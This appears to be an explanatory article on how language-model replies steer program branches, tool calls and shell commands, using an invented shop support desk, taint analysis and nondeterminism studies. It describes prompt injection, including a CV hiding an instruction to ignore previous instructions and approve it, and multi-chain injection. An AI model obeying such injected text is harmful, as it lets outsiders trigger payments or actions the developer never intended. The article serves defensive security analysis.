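# Prompt-derived control flow: when a language model's output decides which code runs

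## What does it mean for a model's output to decide which code runs?

A program's control flow is the order in which its statements run. Branches, function calls and loops set that order. An `if` selects one of two blocks, a call jumps into a function and then returns, and a loop repeats a block until some condition fails. A control-flow graph shows the possible orders, with a node for each statement and an arrow, or edge, from it to every statement that could come next. The computer scientist Frances Allen described such graphs in 1970, and compilers and bug-finding tools still depend on them.

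In an ordinary program, the code contains the rule for choosing which branch to run. A line such as `if order.total > 100` sends orders over 100 down one branch and the rest down another, so anyone who knows the total can predict which branch will run.

Many programs now send text to a large language model (LLM), a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions in everyday language, and then branch on the reply with a line such as `if reply == "yes"`. The code still contains both branches, but the rule that makes the reply "yes" is somewhere in the model's billions of learned numbers. "Prompt-derived control flow" is a fair description of this arrangement, but researchers have no settled name for it.

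### Sending text to a model from code

An LLM call site is the place in the code where a program sends text, called the prompt, to a model and receives its output. Programmers seldom write the whole prompt in advance. They write a prompt template, which is a text with gaps, called placeholders, that the program fills while it runs. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a user's query, a retrieved document and a conversation history as typical contents of a placeholder.

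Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write the whole call as

`o = M(T[p1, ..., pn])`

where T is the template, p1 to pn are the values that fill its placeholders, M is the model and o is the output that later code consumes. "NL/PL" stands for natural language and programming language: a value leaves the code, passes through ordinary prose and comes back as a value again. For the template "Is this refund justified? Order: {order} Message: {message}", n is 2.

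Both papers use "LLM-integrated application" for any software built around such calls. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, requiring a prompt, a set of functions that the model may call and a loop that alternates between the two. The wider definition is more useful for control flow because a model's answer to a single yes-or-no question can decide which code runs, even if the program gives the model no functions to call.

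### Output that decides and output that does not

Saying that a model's output "decides" which code runs means only that a different output, with everything else the same, would have made different statements run. A model-decided branch is any branch, function call, loop condition or executed command whose choice depends on model output in this sense.

Plenty of model output decides nothing. A mail program that puts a model's summary above each message shows different words for different replies, but the same statements run every time. The same goes for a program that files the summary in a database. (Pedants may object that such a program often checks whether the reply is empty, or stops with an error if the reply is not valid JSON, a common text format for structured data. They are right, and those checks are model-decided branches too, mostly dull ones.)

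Storing a model's output can also only delay its effect on which code runs. Suppose a program saves the model's label "fraud" at noon, and a nightly job locks every account with that label. The model's output still determines which branch runs, but twelve hours later and possibly in a different codebase.

Choosing a function is usually different from choosing its input. The line `search_help(reply)` runs the same function whatever the reply is, and only the search terms change. The line `run_shell(reply)` also runs the same function every time, but its input is a command that the computer carries out, so the reply decides which code runs. That is why the definition includes executed commands. Security analysts call an operation a sink if it becomes dangerous once an attacker can influence it. Running a shell command and paying out money are both sinks.

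### A scale from no influence to full programs

Branches decided by a model differ in how much they leave to it. Hugging Face's *What are agents?*, a guide to its Python library smolagents, places them on a scale of zero to three stars and gives a line of code for each level.

| Stars | What the output affects | Line of code | Hugging Face's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in the program's flow | `process_llm_output(llm_response)` | Simple processor |
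| 1 | Which side of an if/else runs | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Router |
| 2 | Which function runs, and its arguments | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Tool call |
| 2 | Whether the program carries on | `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Multi-step agent |
| 3 | Whether another agent starts | `if llm_trigger(): execute_agent()` | Multi-agent |
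| 3 | The code itself | `def custom_tool(args): ...` | Code agent |

Routers are the clearest case. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses customer service as its example: a model sorts queries into general questions, refund requests and technical support, and each kind goes to its own downstream process. Cloudflare publishes sample code with the same three categories, but there the same statement runs next whichever category the model picks. The program uses the category to look up one of three sets of instructions in a table, without an `if`, and passes those instructions to a second model call. The first reply changes the input to the second call, and any effect on which code runs comes a step later.

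The next level needs a mechanism. A tool call is structured model output that names a function and supplies its arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps:

1. The application sends the model a prompt together with a list of functions, each with a name, a description and a schema for its parameters.
2. The model returns a tool call, such as `get_weather` with the location "Paris".
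3. The application runs its own `get_weather` function with that argument.
4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model replies in prose, or with more tool calls.

The model only emits text in an agreed format. The surrounding program runs the code in step 3, so that is where control flow depends on the model's output. By default, the output determines whether the program calls a function, which one, and how many times. A developer can narrow this with a setting that forces one particular function, restricts the choice to a subset, or rules out calls altogether. OpenAI also recommends a strict mode that makes every call fit its schema, which prevents malformed calls but not well-formed calls to the wrong function.

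Putting steps 2 to 4 inside a loop produces an agent loop. Hugging Face's sketch checks `llm_should_continue` at the start of each round, but in practice programs often infer whether to continue from the model's response. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a package for building agents on Claude, describes a loop that runs every tool the model requests, feeds back the results, and repeats until a response contains no tool calls. In the documentation's example, a user asks for some failing tests to be fixed. In the first turn, the model requests the test command, which reports three failures. In the second it requests two files, and in the third it edits one of them and reruns the tests. In the fourth it produces only a sentence stating that the bug is gone, so the loop ends after four turns, a number that nobody set in advance.

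When the model's output picks an operation, a developer can still add a guard, which is ordinary code that can stop the operation before it runs. Anthropic's package lets developers block particular tools, require a person's approval for them, or run their own checking function before each call.

At the top of the scale, one agent's output may start another agent, which has its own loop and functions. Or the model may write code that the application runs directly. That code can contain its own branches and loops, so the model can do more than choose among the program's existing branches. Hugging Face argues that code suits agents better than lists of named functions, because code can nest function calls, store results in variables and define new functions for later use. Hugging Face's *Agents* documents `CodeAgent`, the class its library provides for agents that write code.

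Anthropic's guide uses two categories instead of a scale like Hugging Face's. It separates workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs the process. Routers count as workflows, which can mislead a reader who is worried about control flow, because the programmer defines the set of paths but the model still picks one for each input. If one path pays out money and the other does not, that choice is most of what matters.

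The stars have a similar weakness. They measure how much latitude the program gives the model, not how much damage a bad choice could do. For example, an `if` that decides whether to make a bank transfer gets one star, while a loop that can only search a public help page gets two.

Hugging Face and Anthropic agree that developers should rely as little as they can on a model's output to decide which code runs. Hugging Face's example is a surfing-trip website whose visitors want either to get information or to talk to sales. If visitors click a button to say which, fixed code handles everything. If they write free text instead, a model chooses between the same two branches, and nobody can read the rule it uses the way they can read the button's code.

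### A support desk in two dozen lines

The following invented Python program handles messages for an online shop. Each part follows a pattern from the guides above. The function `ask` sends a prompt and returns the model's text. The function `ask_with_tools` also sends descriptions of the functions in the table `TOOLS`, and the model's reply may contain tool calls. Numbered comments mark the branches that the model's output decides.

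```python
TOOLS = {"search_help": search_help, "order_status": order_status,
         "change_address": change_address}

def handle(ticket):
    order = db.latest_order(ticket.customer_id)
    kind = ask(f"Label this ticket REFUND or OTHER.\n\n{ticket.text}")
    if kind.strip() == "REFUND":                        # 1: which route
        answer = ask("Is this refund justified? Answer yes or no.\n\n"
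                     f"Order: {order.summary}\nTicket: {ticket.text}")
        if answer.strip().lower().startswith("yes"):    # 2: pay or not
            refund(order.id, order.total)
        else:
            pass_to_staff(ticket)
        return
    history = [ticket.text]
    while True:
        reply = ask_with_tools(history, TOOLS)
        if not reply.tool_calls:                        # 3: stop or go on
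            break
        for call in reply.tool_calls:                   # 4: how many calls
            result = TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)      # 5: which function
            history += [call, result]
    send(ticket.customer_id, reply.text)
```

The first model call classifies the ticket. The program fills the template's one placeholder with the customer's message, and the model's reply selects a route at branch 1. Hugging Face calls this a router. Any reply other than the exact word REFUND, including "Refund", sends the ticket down the second route.

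On the refund route, the program calls the model a second time and asks "Is this refund justified?", sending a summary of the order and the customer's message again. Branch 2 checks whether the reply starts with "yes". If it does, the program runs `refund(order.id, order.total)` and the company pays the customer. Such tests tend to be crude, and this one would accept a reply that began with "Yesterday" as well as "Yes, the parcel arrived broken".

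Both arguments of `refund` come from the company's database. The program finds the order through `customer_id`, which comes from the customer's login, so the message can't change which order is refunded or increase the amount. OpenAI's guide similarly advises developers to leave an order number out of the function's parameters when the application already has it, and to let the code supply it. This is good practice and protects the amount and the recipient, but the message can still influence whether the model answers "yes".

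Tickets of the other kind enter an agent loop. Branch 3 ends the loop when a reply contains no tool calls. OpenAI advises developers to assume that one reply may contain several calls, so the model's output also determines how many times the inner loop at branch 4 runs. At branch 5, the program takes a name from the model's output, looks it up in the table, and runs the matching function with arguments that also come from the model. The last line, `send`, always runs after the loop ends and takes only its text from the reply, so it isn't a separate model-decided branch.

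*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of 40 agentic systems, reproduces a similar check from a real program. The prompt tells the model to output "Yes." for an appropriate topic and "No." otherwise, and the code then tests `response.startswith("No")`. The support desk pays only on a yes, but this check has the opposite default. It rejects a topic only if the reply starts with "No", so any other reply passes, even an empty or rambling one.

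### Whose words are in the prompt

Untrusted text is any text that someone outside the program's trusted parties can write or alter. In the support desk, `ticket.text` is untrusted because the customer wrote it, and the shop has no reason to trust the customer. It fills a placeholder in each of the first two calls and comes first in the third call's history. The tools may bring in more untrusted text, for instance if `search_help` returns pages that other customers can comment on.

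That allows prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model does something the developer or user did not intend. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's program that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the trick works, the program takes a different branch, even though the candidate has no access to the program and has not changed its code. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the system and only writes text that it will later process.

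The trick can work because a model receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text. David C points out that current models enforce no security boundary between the two. A database, by contrast, can accept a query and a customer's name through separate channels, so that it never runs the name as a command.

Not every harmful influence is an injection, though. A customer who falsely writes that the parcel arrived broken may also get a "yes", but the model has then done what the developer wanted, given a false premise. A human clerk could be deceived in the same way. The developer put the customer's message in the prompt so that it would affect the answer. Whether an influence is injection, rather than persuasion or lying, depends on the developer's intention, which is not in the code either.

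OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used rankings of security risks, put prompt injection first on its August 2026 list for LLM applications, for the third time running. The ranking rests more on expert judgement than on incident counts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP concedes in its report that prompt injection would not make the top ten on raw incident numbers. OWASP attributes the gap to teams' efforts to stop such attacks before they reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count could also be low because attackers mostly have easier ways in. The evidence is firmer for a related risk that OWASP calls excessive agency, in which a program gives a model more functions, permissions or independence than the job needs. It rose from sixth place to third, and in OWASP's announcement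 (2026) Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity describes it as the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

### How common such decisions are

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* comes closest to directly counting how often a model's output decides which code runs. It covers 917 model outputs at 496 call sites and records what uses each one. Of these, 437 outputs (48%) reach control flow or execution. This includes 401 that steer control flow and 66 that run as code, with 30 doing both. Of the 401 that steer control flow, 139 come from calls that ask for open-ended text rather than labels or yes-or-no answers. For 73% of the outputs that reach control flow or execution, only the program or another model uses the output, so no user sees it before it takes effect.

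All 40 systems in that study are agentic, a kind of software in which one would expect models to decide a lot. Xu and colleagues, in their paper on reachability, cast a wider net. They took Python code from a large collection of public GitHub projects, rebuilt the prompts with plausible values in the placeholders, and ran them to get outputs. This gave 8,119 placeholder-output pairs, each consisting of one value that went into a prompt and the reply that came back. They then labelled every pair by how the value shows up in the reply, using the majority view of three language models. These are the labels that matter most for control flow:

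| Label | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | 914 | 11.3% |
| Category label | 836 | 10.3% |
| Yes/no or other binary decision | 369 | 4.5% |
| Computed number, such as a score | 347 | 4.3% |
| Shell commands | 152 | 1.9% |
| Ranking | 116 | 1.4% |

Adding these rows together would count some pairs more than once, because 76.3% of the pairs carry more than one label and can appear in several rows. A single model output can also contribute more than one pair. For example, the support desk's refund question has two placeholders, so its one "yes" could contribute two pairs to the third row.

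The two sets of figures measure different things, so they do not conflict. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* follows an output to the code that uses it. Xu and colleagues describe the output's form, which only hints at how it is used. A program may only display a category label on a page, so the 10.3% may overstate how often outputs decide which code runs. It may also understate it, because another 13.9% of pairs have output in a fixed JSON format, and a later `if` may read any field in that output.

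Tool calls can be even harder to spot from labels like these. Xu and colleagues also examined six security flaws in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in which an attacker's text led the model to generate actions for the assistant. All six had the label "content expansion", meaning that the model generates new content from the input. It is the most common label in the collection, at 53.9% of pairs, and most of what it covers is presumably harmless prose.

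## Why can reading the code no longer tell you which path will run?

A sceptic could argue that reading the code never told you which path would run. Programs have always branched on user input. They also call functions through pointers, which are variables whose values at run time determine which function runs. Many languages have an `eval`, which runs a string as code.

MITRE, an American non-profit, includes the dangerous version of this habit in its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of kinds of software flaw. It was added in 2010 as *CWE-807*, "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision", and ranked sixth in that year's top 25. One example in the entry is a medical records program that shows a patient's history if it finds a browser cookie called "authenticated". Cookies are stored on the visitor's own computer, so a visitor can set this one to 1 and skip the password.

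Branch 2 of the support desk fits MITRE's definition fairly well, because the check that controls whether a customer gets money depends on input the customer writes. So the sceptic is right that the exposure is old. Branch 2 differs from older cases in how much a reader can learn from the code and in which repairs are available.

Compare two ways of deciding a refund:

```python
if claim.amount < 50:
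    refund(order.id, claim.amount)

if ask(f"Is this refund justified? {ticket.text}").startswith("yes"):
    refund(order.id, order.total)
```

The customer can influence which path runs in both versions, since anyone can claim 49. But someone who reads the first version knows, without running it, that a claim for 49.99 pays out, that a claim for 50 doesn't, and that no single claim can cost the shop 50 or more. They can also spot the bug that lets a claim for minus 10 through. Reading the second version shows only that some messages lead to a payment and others don't.

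MITRE's remedies also fit the second version badly. MITRE recommends keeping the deciding information on the server, or protecting it with a cryptographic code that exposes tampering. Both work for the cookie because the program wrote it. But the customer is supposed to write the ticket, so there is no tampering to detect, and the shop can't keep the customer's reason for wanting a refund on its own server because it doesn't know that reason.

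Spam filters and fraud scores are closer precedents for prompt-derived control flow than pointers or `eval`. For decades they have sorted messages and payments by learned rules that nobody can read in the code. But a spam filter does one job and usually picks between two folders. An LLM reads a stranger's text in the same language as its instructions, and its reply can name a function and supply the arguments.

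### A visible condition with a hidden rule

Analysts often need to know whether a path is feasible, meaning whether any input would make the program take it. Some tools check this by collecting every condition along the path and passing them to a solver. If a path requires `amount < 50` and later `amount > 100`, and `amount` doesn't change in between, the solver reports a contradiction and the analyst can rule out that path.

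For branch 2, the condition in the notation of Xu and colleagues is that

`M(T[p1, p2])` starts with "yes",

where T is the refund question, p1 is the order summary and p2 is the ticket. Suppose p1 records that the customer signed for the parcel and kept it for a year. Is the refund path still feasible? To say yes, the analyst has to find one ticket that gets a "yes", and trying a few hundred might do it. To say no, the analyst has to show that no ticket whatever would work. The second kind of answer is the one that gives a guarantee, and no practical method delivers it for a model with billions of learned numbers and free text as input.

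Many programs reach M through a company's servers, so the numbers aren't available to inspect. Having them would be of limited help, because the rule would be written as an enormous amount of arithmetic, with no line about refunds.

Conditions that depend on a model can also contradict each other. If ordinary code tests `amount < 50` in two places, both tests give the same result, so there are two possible paths. If a program instead asks a model in two places whether the customer is a business, it may get "yes" and then "no", so there are four. With ten such questions, there are 1,024 possible paths instead of 2. Some of them combine things the developer thought were incompatible, such as charging a customer the business price and then applying the refund rules for consumers. Asking once and storing the answer fixes this problem and costs less.

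### A call with no summary

Analysts don't read the code of every function that a program calls. Instead, they use data-flow summaries, which list the inputs that can affect each function's output. The summary for a function that joins two strings, for example, lists both strings. Taint analysis relies heavily on these summaries. It marks values from untrusted sources, follows them through the program, and raises an alarm if one can reach a sink, an operation where untrusted data could do harm. At each function call, it uses the summary to determine whether to mark the result too.

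Researchers were able to write summaries for web requests, for Android's way of starting and stopping apps, and for calls between programming languages because each has readable rules. A model call has no such rules, so, as Xu and colleagues point out, a tool must assume without evidence either that nothing passes from the prompt to the reply or that everything does.

A code scanner that never marks the model's reply as untrusted misses every attack that goes through the model. According to Xu and colleagues, the widely used scanners CodeQL and Semgrep work this way because they treat the reply as opaque.

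To test the opposite choice, Xu and colleagues took 62 Python files containing both a model call and a dangerous operation. They paired each placeholder with each such operation in its file, which gave 353 pairs. Three reviewers judged whether an attacker who controlled the placeholder could use the model's reply to pass content to the operation. The majority said yes for 110 pairs. A tool that flags every pair would catch all 110 but also raise 243 false alarms, so only 31.2% of its alarms would be real.

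That number slightly understates how well the cautious choice would perform. The baseline reports a flow for every pair, even where no code leads from the reply to the operation, so 31.2% is the share of real flows in the sample. A tool that marked every reply as untrusted and then followed it through the code would rule out some of the pairs with no flow. Other methods try to estimate the missing summary one placeholder at a time.

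### How a ticket moves money without reaching the payment

Even with a perfect summary for every model call, ordinary taint analysis would still report nothing about the support desk's refunds. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) explains why by distinguishing two ways one value can influence another.

An explicit flow copies a value or computes with it, as in `y := x + 1`. An implicit flow happens when a value decides whether a statement runs. Their example, for an x that is either 0 or 1, is

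`y := 1; if x = 0 then y := 0`

The variable y starts at 1. If x is 0, the program sets y to 0. If x is 1, the program skips the assignment and y stays at 1. Either way y ends up equal to x, though no statement copies x. In the second case, skipping the assignment passes the information from x to y.

Branch 2 has the same shape, with "has the shop paid?" in the role of y. Here is the argument step by step.

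1. The untrusted value is `ticket.text`, and the sink is `refund(order.id, order.total)`.
2. Both arguments come from the company's database, and no assignment carries any ticket text into them.
3. A tool that checks whether an untrusted value can reach an argument of `refund` therefore answers no, and it is correct.
4. The ticket text does fill a placeholder in the refund question, so the value of `answer` may depend on it. The `if` tests `answer`, and the call to `refund` sits inside that `if`.
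5. Keep the order the same and take two tickets, one that gets a "yes" and one that gets a "no". The shop pays in the first case and doesn't in the second.

So the ticket decides, through an implicit flow, whether the shop issues a refund, and the taint analysis reports nothing. Marking every model reply as untrusted would not change this, because `answer` is not an argument of `refund`. Keeping the ticket out of those arguments protects the shop, but it also removes the only thing the scanner would have detected.

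Denning and Denning's remedy was to give every variable a security class and have the compiler check each `if`, comparing the class of the condition with the class of everything the block could change. They wanted to stop secrets from leaking, but their rules work for any set of classes, including "trusted" and "untrusted". With those two classes, the check catches branch 2, because an untrusted condition controls a trusted payment.

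Taint tools commonly leave this check out because nearly every statement in a program depends on some `if` that tests outside input. If a web server rejects malformed requests, everything it does afterwards depends on the request, so a tool that reported all such flows would report nearly the whole program. An analyst who does examine these flows can dismiss most of them after reading the condition. For example, a dishonest customer can't exploit a line that rejects tickets longer than 10,000 characters. When the condition is a model's reply, the analyst has no rule to read and so no grounds for dismissing the flow.

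A "yes" or "no" carries only one bit, but that is enough to trigger a payment, even though an attacker would need a great many such answers to steal a password. The 353 pairs of Xu and colleagues may undercount such cases, since the reviewers judged whether attacker-influenced *content* could reach the sink. On a strict reading of that question, the answer for the support desk's refund is no.

### Calls that no statement makes

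Building a control-flow graph also requires knowing which function each call enters. The function's name usually appears in the call, but at branch 5 the support desk runs `TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)`, and `change_address` appears only in the table at the top. This is a minor inconvenience in a program of two dozen lines.

Predicting the path from the code is even harder in programs built on agent frameworks, which are libraries that supply the loop and let developers declare the rest. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example in the style of OpenAI's framework. It defines a research agent that can search the web and an operations agent that can send email. The last statement starts the research agent on a request to look up recent news and notify Alice. No statement in the program calls the search function, the operations agent or the email tool. They appear only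 in settings such as `tools=[web_search]` and `handoffs=[handoff(agent=ops_agent)]`, which look like ordinary arguments, but the framework turns them into possible calls.

The guard in that example is a setting too. The line `require_approval="always"` requires a person to approve each email. An analyst who looks for an `if` in front of the email tool won't find one, and may wrongly report the operation as unguarded. Other frameworks put the same information elsewhere, such as in LangGraph's graph of nodes and edges or CrewAI's definitions of tasks and crews.

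The email tool adds another difficulty because the program contains only its label and the address of the server that hosts it. The code that sends the email is on that server, and whoever runs the server can change that code without changing the program.

Web frameworks raise a similar problem. They have long let developers register a function for an address such as `/refund` without ever calling it, but analysts can tell which function will run because a documented rule matches each address to its function. Analysts can also recover the list of registered tools, using graphs built for each agent framework. However, that list shows only which tools the model may call. Wang and colleagues accept that no analysis of the code can settle whether the research agent will search, hand over to the other agent or do neither, so their graph keeps every transfer that the program's structure permits.

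### Same code, same ticket, different path

In practice, M can give different replies to the same prompt, so you can't always treat it as a fixed function, even an unreadable one. When its replies vary, you can't reliably predict today's path even from a recording of yesterday's.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it gives every possible token i a score zᵢ, and the program that runs the model draws a token with probability

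P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is here a setting called the temperature (and no longer the template). A high temperature evens out the probabilities. As T approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes all of the probability, so programmers who want the same reply every time set it to zero.

Setting a model's temperature to zero does not make its output fully repeatable. According to *Method*, the reference page for Anthropic's Ruby library, the default temperature is 1.0 and results "will not be fully deterministic" even at 0.0. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent one open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

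The cause is rounding. Computers store such numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. The last digits of a score can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this can change which token scores highest when two scores are nearly equal.

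Someone whose program only needs a "yes" or a "no" has less reason to worry than the 80 different replies suggest, because a one-word answer has far fewer chances to diverge. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. A plainly justified refund should therefore get the same answer each time, but a doubtful one, for which the shop most needs the check, may not.

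Even a short answer can vary between runs if the model reasons at length first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that tiny rounding differences early in a reasoning model's output can grow into different chains of thought. Changing the number or version of graphics chips was enough to alter replies.

Measurements also show that a model asked to make the same choice repeatedly does not always decide the same way. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a question differed from its majority verdict on that question. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model had eight questions on which more than a fifth of the verdicts differed.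 At temperature zero, the verdicts were more consistent but still varied. These rates are probably higher than they would be for a program that sorts easy cases, because Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality and shuffled their order, and one of the models tended to prefer whichever answer came first.

Programs that branch on a score, with a line such as `if score >= 70`, have the same problem near the threshold. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tested whether agents discriminate between people. In that study, a model at temperature zero repeated its score on 97.3% of the inputs it saw more than once. The study's main model ran through software with no temperature setting, and it gave a different score on roughly two thirds of repeated calls.

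In an agent loop, one different choice changes what the model sees next. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the models. Depending on the model, ten runs of one task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tool calls, and 60% of the splits began in the first two steps. Runs completed the task correctly 90.2% of the time where the sequences stayed most alike, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. All six models date from 2025 or earlier and ran at temperature 1.0, so the exact figures are of limited use now.

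Anyone who runs their own model can remove this variation, but the model will run more slowly. With modified software, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical replies to the Feynman prompt. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the modified software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar feature in SGLang, a program for serving models. The feature is well worth having for debugging, because it lets a developer replay the run that went wrong.

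But a reply can be repeatable without being predictable. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn any file into a short string of digits, always give the same result for the same file, yet nobody can work out in advance which file would produce a chosen string. With deterministic software, the shop can learn exactly how its model answers Monday's ticket. If Tuesday's ticket is the same except for an extra comma, the shop has to run the model again to learn its answer.

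### What a passing test covers

The model can also change while the code stays the same. When a program calls a model over the internet, the provider may update the model, alter its hidden instructions, or move it to different hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. Those probabilities vary even without such changes, for the reasons above, so the researchers flagged only shifts far outside a service's usual range.

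The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services, or a little under one per service per year, and none at OpenAI's 19. Some providers evidently keep their models steadier than others. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

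The method detects shifts in probabilities rather than wrong answers, and at least one of the 37 looks like a superficial change in how a service splits text into tokens. A shift might not affect any refunds. But the shop would have no reason to rerun its tests, because nothing in its own records would have changed.

Developers can also cause this by rewording a prompt. Yagubyan's study of verdicts compared two templates that asked for the same judgement in different words, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. In a code review, such an edit looks like a change to text, even though it can change which code runs.

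A passing test is therefore weaker evidence than it is in ordinary code, where a test that passes on one input normally keeps passing until someone changes the code or something it relies on. A test of branch 2 samples only one of the model's possible replies. Suppose the model wrongly says "yes" to a certain ticket 5% of the time, independently on each attempt. One test of that ticket has a 95% chance of passing, and the chance that twenty tests all pass is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Even after fifty passes with no failures, you could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 6%.

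By the same arithmetic, a customer who sends the ticket twenty times has a 64% chance of at least one payment. The tests also cover only one ticket and one version of the model, and the customer can write a different ticket.

### Treating every reply as an attacker's choice

An analyst can reason about such a program without knowing anything about the model. The program's parser turns each reply into something the program can act on, so the analyst assumes that an attacker picks each reply from all the values the parser will accept, then reads the program as usual. This method is sound, meaning that it includes every path that can really happen, as long as the analyst has the parser and the list of tools right. It is also an over-approximation, because it probably includes many paths that a real model would never cause.

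Applied to the support desk, the worst-case reading gives this:

| Operation | What an attacker who writes the replies could do | What the code still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `refund` | Get a refund for any ticket from a customer with an order | Paying a different amount, refunding another order, or paying twice for one ticket |
| `change_address` | Run it with any arguments, as often as they like | Only what the function itself checks |
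| `order_status` | Look up any order that the function will accept | Only what the function itself checks |
| `send` | Send any text | Sending it to a different customer |

The right-hand column holds for every model, version, temperature and injected instruction, because the argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

The middle column is useful too. If `order_status` accepts any order number, the loop can look up a stranger's order and `send` can mail the details to the customer who asked. If `change_address` accepts a customer number, the loop can redirect somebody else's parcels. And the code limits refunds to one per *ticket*, so a customer who sends three tickets about the same order can collect three refunds, unless `refund` itself refuses to pay twice. A developer could miss all three while worrying about whether the model is clever enough to spot a liar. (The table leaves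 out that the attacker could also keep the loop going.)

The price is false alarms. The worst-case reading treats an excellent model and a tossed coin exactly alike, so it reports that any ticket can get a refund even if the real model has never approved a bad one. Denning and Denning paid the same price in 1977. Their compiler would reject a program such as

`if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`

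whenever the policy forbade a flow from z to y, although the assignment can never run. They saw no way around this in general. A tool that always knew which flows could really happen would also have to know whether an arbitrary computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing had proved in the 1930s that no program can decide that.

In ordinary code, a person can usually dismiss a false alarm by reading the two conditions and noticing that they contradict each other, but an alarm about a model's reply remains until a developer changes the program. The obvious change is to add a guard in ordinary code, such as a rule that caps each automatic refund at 50 and allows only one per order. The shop then loses at most 50 per order, however bad the model is, and can decide whether that loss is acceptable.

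With some programs, an analyst can prove almost nothing by reading the code. If the code contains `run_shell(reply)`, the parser accepts any string, so the attacker can run any command that the account and machine allow. The analyst can also prove little if the program gets its list of tools from a remote server while it is running, because the analyst doesn't know which tools the attacker can choose from.

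### Restricting the output to a fixed list

Developers often respond by narrowing what the model can return. Some model services can force a reply to match a fixed list, so that the support desk's first call returns either REFUND or OTHER and never "Refund" or a paragraph of apology. (Merely asking for one of the two words in the prompt, as the program does now, guarantees nothing.)

Restricting the model's reply to a fixed set of labels prevents parsing accidents, such as counting a reply that begins with "Yesterday" as a yes. It also makes the set of branches finite and known, so a developer can test each one by supplying the label directly, without calling a model. The number of combinations still grows quickly when calls follow one another. Four calls with three possible labels each allow 3⁴ = 81 sequences, though a computer can easily go through them all.

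However, even with a fixed list of labels, the customer's message is still in the prompt and can influence whether the model picks REFUND or OTHER. The same problem occurs in one of the examples in MITRE's entry, where a program reads the visitor's role from a cookie. Even if the program accepted only "user" or "admin", a visitor could claim to be an administrator by writing "admin" in the cookie.

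A list of allowed answers can make matters slightly worse if it has no option for uncertainty. A model that must answer REFUND or OTHER will return one of them even when a ticket is in a language it handles badly or asks for two things at once, and the program can't tell that answer from a well-founded one. Adding UNSURE gives the model an answer for such cases, but an attacker has no reason to steer the model towards it.

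If we assume the worst case, a list is therefore as dangerous as its most dangerous entry. A shop can let customers influence the model as much as they like if the model can only choose which of three help pages to show. But if one entry leads to a payment, the shop needs a guard on the payment, even if it shortens the list from ten labels to two.

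## What can go wrong when the model chooses a route, a permission or a command?

The harm a model-decided branch can do depends mostly on what the model's output controls. An attacker who influences the model gains little if it only picks which handler reads a message, more if it grants access to something, still more if it picks from a list of powerful tools, and most if it writes code that the program then runs. Each case calls for a different safeguard, and none of these safeguards gives complete protection.

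### Picking a route

```python
route = ask(f"Pick REFUND, ORDERS or OTHER.\n\n{ticket.text}").strip()
HANDLERS.get(route, handle_other)(ticket)
```

The customer can influence this router's label, and so can anyone whose words the customer pastes or forwards. At worst, a message reaches the most dangerous handler in the table or gets past a topic filter the developer relies on.

Many programs pass a message through several model calls, so injected text has to survive all of them. To study this, Capitella, in *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*, built a demonstration program called Workout Planner, modelled on applications that the security company WithSecure had tested. It makes four calls:

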